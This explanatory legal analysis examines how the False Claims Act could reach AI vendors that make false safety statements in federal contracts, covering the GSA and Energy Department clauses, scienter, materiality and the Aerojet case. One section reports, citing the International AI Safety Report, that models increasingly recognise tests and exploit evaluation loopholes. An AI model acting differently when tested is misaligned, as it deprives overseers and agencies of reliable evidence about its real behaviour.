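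Some of the strongest safety language is in the letter but not the clause. The letter requires AI systems to be tested for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before the department puts them into operation. It also directs contracting officers to judge bidders partly on their ability to reduce risk. These are instructions to the department's staff, so the testing requirement would bind a vendor only if the contract included it. The instruction about judging bidders could still help the government, because it is evidence that safety affected who won the contract.

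### The GSA clause

GSA's clause, numbered 552.239-7001, could reach many more vendors. The agency announced it on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its procurement regulations before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA intended to include the clause in a November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. Contracting officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts.

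The clause mostly protects government data, but two of its reporting deadlines could matter for safety. A vendor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially weakens the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The seven-day rule also covers changes that make the model materially more biased, less truthful or worse at its work.

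These deadlines make it risky for a vendor not to report a change. Suppose a vendor loosens the filter that stops its model from writing code for cyberattacks, doesn't tell the agency, and sends three more monthly invoices. The government could use the theory of implied certification, since the vendor would have sent each invoice without disclosing a change it had a duty to report. A vendor that weakened its guardrails under the GSA clause would have a week to report it, while MORSECORP took eleven months to correct its score after the consultant's report.

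The seven-day rule applies only when something changes. If outside researchers discover that the filter never worked, the vendor hasn't weakened anything and may not owe the agency a notice. The same could be true if the model broke into another company's network with all its usual guardrails in place. The 72-hour rule might cover the break-in, but only if it also violated the clause, for example by exposing agency data. An agency that wants to hear about every serious incident would still need to require that in the contract.

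The Energy Department's rule on changes is stricter than GSA's in one respect, since it requires vendors to give notice before they make a change, though it doesn't say how long before. GSA's fixed number of days would make a violation easier to prove, because a court could compare the date of the software update with the date of the notice.

GSA also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of a model's safety, truthfulness and bias. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, it can ask for documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles," even though it removed the list of those principles from the clause. A vendor could reasonably be unsure what such a request covers, and it's hard to prove that someone lied in answer to an unclear question. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that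 the government should use requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public can understand. The clause's main accuracy standard is also loose. The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether it had done so.

### What the texts leave out

Each text excludes some purchases entirely and omits some duties from the purchases it covers.

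| Text | Purchases it doesn't cover | Limits on its safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-26-04 | National security systems; AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. Optional for models under free, open-source licenses | Requires agencies to request documents but doesn't require vendors to run tests |
| Energy Department clause | National security systems; management and operating contracts; purchases in which AI isn't a predominant function | Requires an account of red-teaming on request but doesn't require red-teaming |
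| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | AI that stays inside a contractor's own systems; products that don't use a language model to process government data | Requires notice when guardrails weaken, but not when a vendor finds an old flaw |

National security systems include computer systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. A dangerous failure would probably matter most in these systems. OMB and the Energy Department encourage officials to apply the rules to them where practicable, but don't require it. An intelligence agency can still write its own testing requirements into a contract, and a vendor that lied about meeting them could be liable under the False Claims Act. But each agency has to come up with these requirements itself, and the public may never see them.

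The Energy Department's exception for management and operating contracts is also large. Outside organizations use these contracts to run most of the national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. The department said that applying the policy to basic and applied research was complicated and that it would issue further guidance. Until it does, a laboratory operator that buys an AI model for its scientists doesn't have to use the clause.

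Neither the OMB memo nor the Energy Department clause requires a vendor to have a safety framework or to follow the one it has. Published summaries of the GSA clause don't mention such a duty either. Some states require large developers to publish frameworks, but a federal contract doesn't automatically adopt a state's requirements. A company could therefore publicly promise to stop deploying any model that crosses a danger threshold, break that promise, and still comply with its federal contracts.

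The Energy Department clause may avoid this problem. It requires advance notice of material changes to "safety policies" that are likely to affect the government's outputs, and a safety framework is a kind of safety policy. A vendor would probably reply that the term means the rules for what a model will and won't say, since the clause puts it next to content-moderation settings. That reply would be strongest if the vendor had changed only a commitment about future models, and weaker if it had removed a safeguard from the model the department was using.

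The Pentagon may eventually supply a more detailed list of requirements. In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told it to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into its procurement rules. The section is mainly about protecting AI systems from threats such as theft and tampering, so it would be more likely to lead to cases like the cybersecurity ones than to cases about dangerous behavior. It also doesn't bind contractors directly, so AI vendors have nothing to certify under it until the Pentagon puts requirements into its contracts.

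Congress wanted the Pentagon to extend its existing security programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, rather than create new ones. That program has itself been delayed. A July notice from Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy (2026), the Pentagon's procurement policy office, cites a July 13 memo that suspended the move to the program's second phase, in which many more contractors would have needed an outside assessor to check their security. If the Pentagon ties its AI requirements to the same program, they could be delayed too.

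### Sales through resellers

Many AI developers don't bill the government directly. An agency may pay a reseller or cloud provider, which then pays the developer. OMB calls such arrangements common and warns that the information an agency can get will depend on whether the developer is willing to cooperate through the intermediary.

The developer can still be liable for causing the reseller's false claims. Suppose a developer gives a reseller a system card that falsely describes a model as red-teamed. The reseller believes the card, attaches it to its bid, wins the contract and bills the agency. The developer can be liable because it knew the description was false, even though the reseller didn't know and so isn't liable.

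The Supreme Court applied this idea to a hardware supplier in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). A subcontractor falsely marked electron tubes as meeting military specifications and sold them to a company, which put them in radio kits for the Army and billed the Army. The subcontractor was liable under the Act even though it had not billed the Army itself. Swiss Automation, the Illinois parts maker that settled over poorly protected drawings, was in a similar position.

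Courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the false claim and whether the claim was a foreseeable result, so a developer is not responsible for every federal invoice connected to its product. A developer that offers a government edition of its model and writes a safety summary for resellers to use in federal bids could hardly say that it didn't expect federal invoices. The case against the developer would be much harder to make if a small reseller had downloaded its public system card and added it to a bid without asking, because the developer might not have known that the reseller existed.

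Contract clauses can make the chain easier to trace. The Energy Department requires contractors to pass its clause down to subcontractors at every level. GSA requires this only for subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use best efforts to vet them. Wiley notes that GSA's rule lets contractors show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors. A signed attestation would be valuable evidence because it would record what the developer told the reseller and when.

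GSA's rule may not cover some developers. If a cloud provider runs a model on its own servers, the developer may never handle the agency's data, so the provider wouldn't have to pass the clause down to the developer. Will reports that Nvidia argued for this approach during the comment period, on the grounds that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model. Such a developer would have no duty under the clause to report that it had weakened the model's guardrails. It could still be liable for causing a false claim if it lied to the cloud provider about the guardrails, since that kind of liability doesn't require the developer to have signed anything.

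Resellers can also introduce their own falsehoods. A reseller might retrain a model for security work, weaken its safeguards, and then give the agency the developer's original system card. The reseller would then be the natural defendant, and the developer might not have done anything wrong. The Energy Department clause requires vendors that modify someone else's model to explain their changes when the department asks.

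### A $12 million example

In this invented example, an AI company sells the Energy Department access to a model for $12 million over two years. It sells directly to the department and sends 24 monthly invoices of $500,000 each. The contract contains the April 2026 clause, and the model isn't part of a national security system.

The company releases nine versions of the model to the department during the contract, including the original. Before the first invoice, and again with each update, the contracting officer uses the clause to ask what red-teaming the company did before deployment. Each time, the company replies in writing that it red-teamed every version before release. But it didn't red-team four of the nine, including the first.

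The invoices record only that the department received a month of access. The model works well throughout the contract, and nobody at the department knows of any harm from the untested versions.

The company's answers are reports made during performance. It gave the first before any payment, so all 24 invoices followed at least one false answer. The government would have a weaker case if the contracting officer had never asked. The clause didn't require red-teaming, so the government would have to find a false statement elsewhere, perhaps in a system card attached to the company's bid. If the company had admitted from the start that it was skipping some of the tests, the department could have decided whether to keep buying the model.

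## When a safety statement is false and the company knows it

For an untrue safety statement to create liability, the government or the relator must prove that it was false as courts define the term, and that the company knew it was false or consciously took the risk that it was. Some statements are much easier to prove false than others. The table ranks four kinds that an AI vendor might make to an agency, starting with the easiest to prove false.

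| Kind of statement | Example | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Past fact | "We ran this test and got this result" | Test logs, or the lack of any |
| Present control | "We store the weights under these protections" | An inspection, or system records from the same date |
| Promise | "We will follow our safety framework" | Evidence that the company didn't intend to, on the day it promised |
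| Judgment | "The model is safe" | Evidence that the company didn't believe it or had no basis for it |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model, so an agency has reason to ask how the vendor protects them.

### Past tests and present protections

A statement that a test was run is easy to check because the test either happened or didn't. In *United States ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives*, Greenaway (2020) wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a claim is factually false when the facts in it are untrue, and legally false when the claimant wrongly certifies that it followed a rule on which payment depends. A report of a test that never happened is factually false. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) gives the similar example of a contractor that bills for gunpowder and delivers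 sawdust.

The vendor's best defense would be to dispute what its words meant. "Red-teamed" could describe six weeks of attacks by outside specialists or an afternoon of two employees typing in hostile questions. A vendor that did only the second and wrote "red-teamed" may have made a true but weak statement. The government could check a more specific statement, such as "outside specialists attacked the model for six weeks."

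Statements about current protections are nearly as easy to check, but they go out of date. Suppose a vendor tells an agency in January that only 40 employees can copy the weights, and in June it gives 400 more people access. The January statement was true when the vendor made it, so the government would need a later false statement or a later invoice that concealed the change. *CMMC Affirmation Trap* (Chopra 2026) describes how the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program handles this problem. Every year, a senior executive must affirm that the company has met the security requirements and will keep meeting them. Each affirmation is a new statement that can be false when it is made. An agency worried about stolen weights could ask an AI vendor for the same yearly affirmation.

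### Accurate statements that mislead

A vendor's description of its protections might be true of its main data center while its researchers keep unprotected copies of the model weights elsewhere. The leading case on such omissions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016).

Yarushka Rivera died of a seizure at 17 after years of treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her mother and stepfather sued the clinic's owner, alleging that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy. The codes accurately described the type of service, but anyone reading them would have assumed that qualified people had provided it.

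The Court held unanimously that a bill can be false in this way, at least when it makes specific representations about the goods or services and the seller's silence about breaking an important requirement makes those representations misleading half-truths. The Court gave the example of a land seller who tells the buyer about two planned roads nearby but not about a third that might cut through the property.

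The clinic's owner argued that a partial disclosure misleads only if it first revealed something unfavorable. The Court disagreed, quoting a standard legal treatise under which a statement containing only good news can be as false as one in which every fact is untrue. This is a serious problem for a system card that reports results selectively. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether its model will help with hacking. The model helps in 3%, 4%, 12%, 15% and 20% of attempts, and the developer publishes only the 3%. That number is accurate, but the developer's own records would show the four results it left out.

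Lower courts disagree about how much an invoice has to contain before it can be a half-truth. According to Benedetto and colleagues, the Ninth Circuit treats the Supreme Court's two conditions as mandatory, while the Fourth Circuit doesn't. In the Fourth Circuit's case, Triple Canopy had supplied guards for an air base in Iraq. Its invoices listed only guards and hours, and omitted that some guards had failed to meet the contract's marksmanship standard. The court allowed the case to proceed because anyone reading the invoices would have assumed the guards could shoot. A vendor whose invoices list only "one month of model access" would therefore have a stronger defense in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, than in the Fourth, which includes Virginia.

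### Promises the company did not mean to keep

Under ordinary fraud law, a promise is a false statement if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. Suppose a vendor promises in its bid to follow its safety framework throughout the contract. A year later, a competitor releases a stronger model, and the vendor drops its testing commitments to catch up. The vendor has broken its promise, but the promise wasn't false when it was made. It would have been false if the vendor's executives had already approved a new framework without those commitments when they submitted the bid.

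Greenaway quotes a related rule from securities law, under which a projection is untrue if the speaker has no reasonable, genuine belief in it or no basis for it. A court could apply the same rule to a vendor's promises, though it wouldn't have to. The "no basis" part might be more useful. If a company promises to test every new version for help with biological weapons but employs nobody who could run such a test, its promise has no basis, even if its executives hoped to keep it.

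It is difficult to prove what a company intended when it promised to follow its safety framework. Developers make this harder by reserving the right to revise their frameworks, since they can change the document instead of breaking the promise. The government would have a stronger case against the statement "We follow our framework," because it describes current practice and can be disproved with test records.

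### Whether an opinion can be false

"The model is safe" is an opinion, and the appeals courts disagree about when an opinion can be false. The main cases come from hospice care. Medicare pays for a hospice only if a doctor certifies that the patient probably has six months or less to live, and honest doctors often get this wrong.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. AseraCare Inc* (2019), the government's expert reviewed 223 patients of a large hospice company and concluded that 123 hadn't qualified for hospice care. A jury found the claims for 104 of them false. The trial judge ordered a new trial, and the appeals court agreed that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors can't by itself make a claim false. Carlton Fields' *US v. AseraCare* explains that the government needs an objective falsehood, meaning a flaw it can demonstrate with verifiable facts. The government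 might show that the doctor never looked at the records, didn't believe the prognosis, relied on facts they knew were wrong, or reached a conclusion no reasonable doctor could have.

The Third Circuit disagreed six months later and rejected the objective falsehood requirement. The relators' expert had reviewed 47 patients' records and thought 35% of the certifications lacked support. The hospice's expert thought a reasonable doctor could have approved every one. Judge Greenaway held that this disagreement was enough for a jury to consider whether the claims were false. Congress made falsity and scienter separate elements, and in his view the trial judge had mixed them up by requiring proof that a doctor had lied. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the objective falsehood requirement, according to Akin Gump's *When Can Opinions be False and Result in False Claims Act Liability*. The Supreme Court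 declined to review the Third Circuit's decision, as Troutman Pepper's *A Difference of Opinion Remains* (2021) reports.

Two specialists may read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe enough for the agency's staff. If that disagreement is the only evidence, the vendor should win before trial under the Eleventh Circuit's rule. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the case could reach a jury, and the vendor would have to rely on the government's difficulty in proving scienter.

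The choice of rule may matter less in the cases most worth bringing, because a vendor whose executives called a model safe while privately believing it was dangerous could lose under either rule. A vendor whose executives made an honest misjudgment should win under either rule, but it might spend several more years in litigation under the Third Circuit's, which would make it willing to pay more to settle.

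Medicare's rules also require hospices to have medical documentation that supports the prognosis, so an expert can compare the doctor's opinion with the file. No comparable federal rule sets out what evidence an AI developer needs before it calls a model safe. The government would do better to look for factual claims within a vendor's opinion about safety. A vendor that writes "our testing shows that the model is safe" has also stated that it did some testing and that the results were good.

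Courts are also divided over whether a statement can be false if it rests on a company's reasonable but mistaken reading of a rule. That could matter for contract terms such as "red-teaming" or "material change." Hogan Lovells reports that most courts to reach the question since 2023 have said no, which is the answer the firm favors. The Seventh Circuit appeared to disagree in a 2025 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly. The firm thought the Supreme Court would probably have to resolve the split, but the Court declined to hear Lilly's appeal on May 18, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026).

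### Why AI test results are harder to check than an SPRS score

Every defense contractor calculates its SPRS score by the same public rule, which sets how many points to subtract for each unmet requirement. Two assessors may disagree about whether a company has met a requirement, but because the point values are fixed, an outside consultant could show that MORSECORP's score was wrong.

AI evaluations have no shared rule like this. If a vendor reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with hacking, that figure depends on which requests the testers chose, how they worded them, how often they repeated each one, what tools the model could use, and whether the vendor's filters were on. Another competent team might get 80% from the same model, and neither figure would be false. The vendor may also have updated the model since the test, so that 98% describes a version it no longer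 sells.

The model can also affect its own score. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that over the previous year it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, the developer can report its score accurately and still tell the agency little about how the model will behave in real use. Cybersecurity assessors don't have this problem, because an unencrypted laptop stays unencrypted during an inspection.

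This variation makes it easier for a dishonest vendor to defend a flattering number as one of several honest measurements. It also creates more ways to tell a half-truth. Suppose the developer's researchers noticed that in a third of the transcripts the model remarked that it was being tested, and the developer reported the good score in its system card without mentioning this. The omission could mislead an agency as badly as a wrong number would.

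A vendor can state the conditions of the test, including the version, the settings, the number of attempts and any doubts its researchers had. These details make the statement less misleading but easier to disprove, since each is a past fact. The vendor can also claim less. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A statement that testing could not rule out this risk is much harder to attack in court than a statement that the model cannot help a novice.

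### What the company believed

After proving that a statement was false, the government still has to prove scienter. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court centered that inquiry on what the company actually believed. The defendants, SuperValu and Safeway, ran pharmacies that often had to bill government health programs at their "usual and customary" prices. Both offered discounts to the public. According to the relators, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a cholesterol drug over several years, while reporting prices as high as $108.

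The lower courts had ruled for the companies on scienter. They reasoned that someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the full retail price, so it didn't matter whether the companies themselves had read it that way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Scienter depends on what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, so a company can't avoid liability with an interpretation that its lawyers find afterward. The justices did not decide what SuperValu and Safeway had believed.

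The opinion includes a hypothetical driver who sees a sign limiting traffic to "reasonable speeds." The sign is vague, but if a police officer had told the driver earlier that day that anything over 50 miles per hour was unreasonable, the driver could hardly defend going 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently. Within days of the decision, the Justice Department cited it in the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) against the insurer Cigna, which had argued that the rules in its case were ambiguous.

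An AI vendor that ran only an automated scan might later make Cigna's argument, claiming that a scan counts as "red-teaming." Even if some experts agreed, the argument would fail if the vendor's staff had written at the time that they were skipping red-teaming and running a scan instead. If the staff sincerely thought a scan was red-teaming, the vendor would have a good defense, although a jury might doubt that anyone in the industry believed it.

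The government doesn't have to show that the company was certain its statement was false. The Court described deliberate ignorance as knowing of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to find out. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway. Both definitions require some awareness of the risk. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a company can also be reckless if it was unaware of a risk so obvious that it should have known about it. That question might matter for an executive who signs a statement about testing without thinking about it. Chopra warns defense contractors that signing without checking may expose them to an accusation of reckless disregard, which is sensible advice even though the law is unsettled.

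Courts also disagree about whether the company must have known that its false statement mattered to the government. Lower courts have generally required this knowledge in implied certification cases, as Benedetto and colleagues explain. In 2025, the Fifth Circuit did not require it in a case about express falsehoods, and it upheld summary judgment for the relators on one group of a medical practice's claims. Even where courts require this knowledge, the agency doesn't have to state everything that matters to it. In an example from *Escobar*, a supplier that sells the government guns that don't shoot knows that this matters, even if the contract never mentions it.

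### Logs, messages and signatures

Companies seldom admit they knew a statement was false, so courts infer what they believed from their records. Instructions to keep something out of writing can be some of the best evidence. The relators in the pharmacy case had emails in which SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach." They also had a document warning Safeway employees not to put price matching in writing to stores, because the official policy was that Safeway didn't match prices.

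An AI developer would probably have detailed records of its safety tests. Evaluation software can log the model version, the time of the test and every output. Suppose the logs contain no hacking test for version 4. On March 3, a tester messages the release manager that there isn't time to run one. On March 5, the manager signs a summary for the agency stating that the test is complete. The logs would show that the statement was false, and the message would show that the manager who signed it knew, so the government would have little need for an expert witness on either point.

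The case is weaker if no single person knew all these facts. A tester may know that nobody ran the test but not what the salesperson told the agency, and the salesperson may sincerely believe the statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove knowledge by adding together what innocent employees each knew. Requiring an executive to sign off on the statement after hearing from the testers would ensure that one person knows both what was tested and what the agency was told.

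### The black-box defense

AI vendors have a defense that the asphalt suppliers in Ohio didn't, because nobody, including the developer, fully understands why a large model produces a particular output. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, November 2025) argues that a contractor could reasonably say it didn't know about a model's bias or false outputs because they emerged from the system, or from gradual drift in its performance, and not from anything a person did.

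Lack of knowledge is a strong defense when the disputed statement is about the model's behavior. Suppose a vendor tests its model thoroughly and tells the agency that the model refuses to write malware. Six months later, an analyst finds an odd phrasing that gets around the refusal. The vendor's statement was wrong, but the vendor didn't know that when it made the statement. Once it learns of the analyst's discovery, it can no longer repeat the statement in good faith.

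The defense is weak when the statement is about what the company's staff did. How a neural network works has no bearing on whether anyone ran a test in March, who approved the results, or whether engineers turned off a filter before delivery.

A vendor could also damage its own case by raising the black-box defense. If nobody can know what a model will do, a vendor that told an agency its model would "never" assist a cyberattack stated as fact something it knew it couldn't know. *SuperValu* quotes an old rule that it is enough for fraud if the speaker is "conscious that he has neither knowledge nor belief" in the thing asserted. The defense therefore works much better for a vendor that told the agency about its uncertainty.

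Fina and Suzor also expect the evidence in these cases to be unusually complicated. Relators may need the model's architecture, its training data, and records of its inputs and outputs, and vendors will call much of this a trade secret. By the time of the lawsuit, the model may no longer exist in the form the agency bought, so someone has to preserve the evidence early. Cases about a model's behavior are therefore likely to be slow and expensive. A case about a skipped test could avoid most of these problems, since the main evidence would be a gap in the logs and a few emails.

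### Resellers that cannot check

A reseller may have to vouch for a model it can't inspect, without the test logs, which the developer may refuse to share. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that the developer can be liable for false claims it causes. Whether the reseller is also liable depends on what it knew or suspected.

A reseller with no reason to doubt a false system card lacks scienter. But a reseller may notice that the card covers version 3 of the model when it is selling version 5. If it decides not to ask about the mismatch, the government can argue deliberate ignorance. If it asks, gets no answer and signs anyway, the government can argue recklessness, because the unanswered question shows that the reseller was aware of the risk.

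The reseller can reduce this danger by attesting only to what it knows, for example that "the developer told us on June 1 that it red-teamed this version." That is a past fact the reseller can prove with an email. But the statement would still be a half-truth if one of the developer's engineers had also told the reseller that the testing never happened. An agency might reasonably find this limited statement unsatisfying, but it would know whom to ask for proof.

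### The $12 million contract

In the hypothetical Energy Department contract, the company's written answers about red-teaming were statements of past fact. If nobody red-teamed the four skipped versions at all, the answers were literally false, and the government wouldn't need to argue about opinions or half-truths.

The 24 invoices would be harder to challenge on their own because each records only a month of access. A court that requires specific representations might find none in them. But the Act also imposes liability for a false statement that is material to a false or fraudulent claim. The government would therefore focus on the written answers and argue that the company used them to keep getting paid.

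The example so far doesn't show what anyone at the company knew. If the employee who wrote the answers had a copy of the testing schedule with four blank rows, that would be strong evidence of actual knowledge. The employee might instead have pasted the same sentence into every reply without asking anyone. Then, if there had been no hint of a problem, the company would have a real defense, and the question the Supreme Court left open about obvious risks might decide the case. But if a tester had already complained that version 3 went out untested, pasting the sentence again would look reckless.

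Liability also depends on when the company learned the truth. Suppose everyone involved believed the answers until just after the tenth invoice, when an internal review found that nobody had red-teamed the first version, and the company kept billing without correcting anything. The first ten invoices would probably be safe from liability because the company believed its statements when it sent them, but the remaining 14, worth $7 million, would not. MORSECORP was in much the same position when it left its old score in place after the consultant's report.

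The black-box defense wouldn't help, since the department isn't complaining about anything the model did. The defense would be more useful if the company had written only that each version was "safe for the department's use." The government would then have to prove that the company didn't believe the statement or had no reasonable basis for it, and two years without known harm would be evidence for the company.

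## Whether the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay

A vendor can knowingly lie to an agency without violating the False Claims Act, because the lie must also be material. If the agency would have paid the same amount had it known the truth, the government will probably lose. The outcome is hard to predict for AI vendors because it depends on how agencies react to bad news about a product they have been buying for only a few years.

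### What the Supreme Court requires

In *Escobar*, the case about unlicensed staff at a mental health clinic, the U.S. Supreme Court called the Act's materiality standard "demanding," although the Act's definition sounds easy to meet. The Court focused on how the recipient of the false statement acted or would likely act. A fact is material if a reasonable buyer would give it weight, or if the seller had reason to know that this particular buyer did.

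The Justice Department had argued for a simpler rule, under which a breach is material whenever the contractor knows that it entitles the government to refuse payment. At oral argument, the government's lawyers accepted that this rule would apply to a clinic whose health contract required American-made staplers. If the clinic hid its foreign staplers, it would violate the Act even if it treated every patient properly and the government routinely paid clinics that it knew were using them. The Court rejected this rule, which would have made breaches material even when no official would ever use the right to refuse payment.

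The clinic's owner wanted to limit liability to requirements that the government had expressly labeled as conditions of payment. The Court also rejected that rule, partly because agencies might respond by labeling every requirement that way. Such a label is evidence of materiality, but it isn't conclusive.

In the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021), government lawyers drew four factors from the opinion:

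- whether the government expressly made the requirement a condition of payment
- whether the requirement goes to the "essence of the bargain"
- whether the violation is significant
- what the government did when it actually knew about this violation or similar ones

Many federal appeals courts now weigh such factors together and treat none as decisive, according to K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026).

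The essence of the bargain depends on what the agency is buying. An agency that wants a model to help biologists handle data on dangerous pathogens has good reason to care whether the vendor tested the model's ability to assist with biological weapons, while one that wants summaries of staff meetings might not care.

The Court's most specific guidance concerns the government's own conduct. If an agency pays a claim in full although it actually knows that the contractor broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement isn't material. Regularly paying that type of claim despite such knowledge is "strong evidence" of the same thing. A plaintiff can support materiality by showing that the contractor knew the government consistently refused to pay over such breaches.

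### Aerojet Rocketdyne

The best court test of these ideas in cybersecurity is Brian Markus's suit against Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines for the Pentagon and NASA. Markus became the company's senior director for cybersecurity compliance in June 2014. According to the complaint, he refused in July 2015 to sign documents saying that the company met the government's security requirements, then reported the problem internally. Aerojet fired him that September, and he sued in October. The Justice Department declined to take over the case in June 2018, so he continued it alone.

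Aerojet argued that it had told its customers about its shortcomings and that they had hired it anyway. It didn't claim that it had complied with the rules. In *Memorandum & Order re: Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2019), Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected all four versions of this defense at that stage.

Aerojet's main argument was that the agencies knew about its security problem. Shubb answered that, by Markus's account, they knew only part of the truth, because Aerojet had chosen which data to report. One of Aerojet's own exhibits supported Markus. It showed that a Pentagon official had told a contracting officer that the department couldn't waive its security rules, even for an urgent contract, but that Aerojet could probably comply without much trouble. The official had based that prediction on Aerojet's letter. If the letter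 understated the problem, the contracting officer relied on advice based on that understatement.

Aerojet also pointed out that the Pentagon and NASA had kept giving it contracts after learning of the suit, and that the Justice Department had declined to join. Shubb replied that materiality depended on the government's view when it signed and paid the contracts in dispute. The department's refusal to join was not evidence about the merits, since it may have lacked the lawyers, and it had also declined to join *Escobar*.

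Aerojet also argued that its contracts were for rocket engines and missile defense, not cybersecurity. But it needed sensitive technical information to do that work, and the rules restricted what a contractor with poor security could do with that information. An AI vendor could similarly argue that the agency bought a model, not a safety report. That argument would be weakest if the agency had used the report to decide which tasks to give the model.

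Finally, Aerojet argued that the whole defense industry was breaking the rules and the Pentagon knew it. Shubb thought the size of Aerojet's compliance gaps could matter even if the Pentagon never expected perfection, and Aerojet hadn't shown that the government knowingly paid any company with gaps that large.

In 2019 the judge had to assume that Markus's allegations were true. By 2022 both sides had evidence, which Shubb reviewed in the court's *Memorandum and Order re: Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2022). A 2014 outside audit had found that Aerojet fully met only five of 59 required controls. The company then sent several agencies a chart listing ten as met, and never explained the difference. According to the Justice Department's filing, it told the Air Force that it complied with most of the controls. Aerojet did not dispute that an auditing firm had broken into its network within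 four hours.

Shubb let the main claim go to trial because a jury could find the omissions material. Compliance was an express term of the contracts, and the government could hardly protect its information without knowing how well contractors were protecting it. Because Markus was arguing fraudulent inducement, the jury would also have to find that the omissions caused the government to sign, meaning that it would have refused or insisted on different terms if it had had full information.

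The ruling also left only seven of the complaint's 18 contracts in the case. Aerojet had won six after the suit began, and Markus couldn't prove that five others contained the security clauses. Markus lost a separate claim of false certification too, which rested on an invoice under a contract signed after the suit began. A relator suing an AI vendor could likewise lose claims over some orders if the agency had left a safety clause out of them.

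The trial opened on April 26, 2022, according to Baker McKenzie's *Aerojet Settlement Signals DOJ's Sustained Focus on Combatting Cyber Fraud* (2022). The Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* (2022) reports that the two sides settled on the second day for $9 million, of which Markus received $2.61 million. So the jury never decided whether five controls instead of ten would have changed the government's decision. Shubb's orders show that a cybersecurity case can reach a jury on materiality, but they don't bind other judges.

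### The case against Dell

A suit against Dell, *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), failed on the same element. Phillip Adams's complaint alleged that Dell had sold the government computers with "hardware trojans," hidden vulnerabilities that an attacker could use to lock the government out of its own machines.

Judge Thomas Hogan dismissed the suit in October 2020 because Adams hadn't alleged that Dell had to comply with federal security policies to get paid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Defeats False Claims Suit Alleging Hardware Vulnerabilities* (2020). The policies did "not require defect-free products," Hogan wrote, as quoted in Covington's *Cybersecurity and Government Contracting False Claims Act Considerations* (2021). Dell could have met any applicable policy by helping to fix vulnerabilities as they appeared.

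Adams tried to revive the suit with a new complaint. On March 29, 2022, eight weeks after Shubb sent the Aerojet case to trial, Hogan refused to allow it. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Whistleblower Unable to Revive Hardware Vulnerability Suit* (2022) reports that the new complaint identified no statement by Dell and still didn't adequately allege materiality.

The two judges may have ruled differently because of the facts rather than any disagreement about the law. Markus could point to contract terms that required security and to letters in which Aerojet allegedly misdescribed its security, while Adams could point only to a flaw in a product. A relator who sues because a prompt gets around a model's safeguards would be in much the same position as Adams, since few buyers expect those safeguards to be perfect. A relator who sues over a vendor's false account of its testing would be closer to Markus.

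### The labels in AI contracts

In M-26-04, the White House memo on AI purchasing, OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant transparency requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract." The stated purpose of this short passage, headed "Materiality Requirement," is to help agencies terminate a contract for default (end it because the contractor failed to perform) when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The memo doesn't mention the False Claims Act.

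Some law firms nevertheless expect the wording to support suits under the Act. Baker Botts says it appears designed to establish materiality under *Escobar*. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) more cautiously lists False Claims Act liability among the risks of failing to meet a "material" requirement. The wording may help establish materiality, but little in the text suggests that it was designed to do so.

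The stated purpose could help either side in court. An agency that would end a contract over missing safety documents presumably cares about them. But the memo envisions termination after the vendor refuses to fix the problem, so a vendor could argue that an agency following the memo would have kept paying while it waited for better documents.

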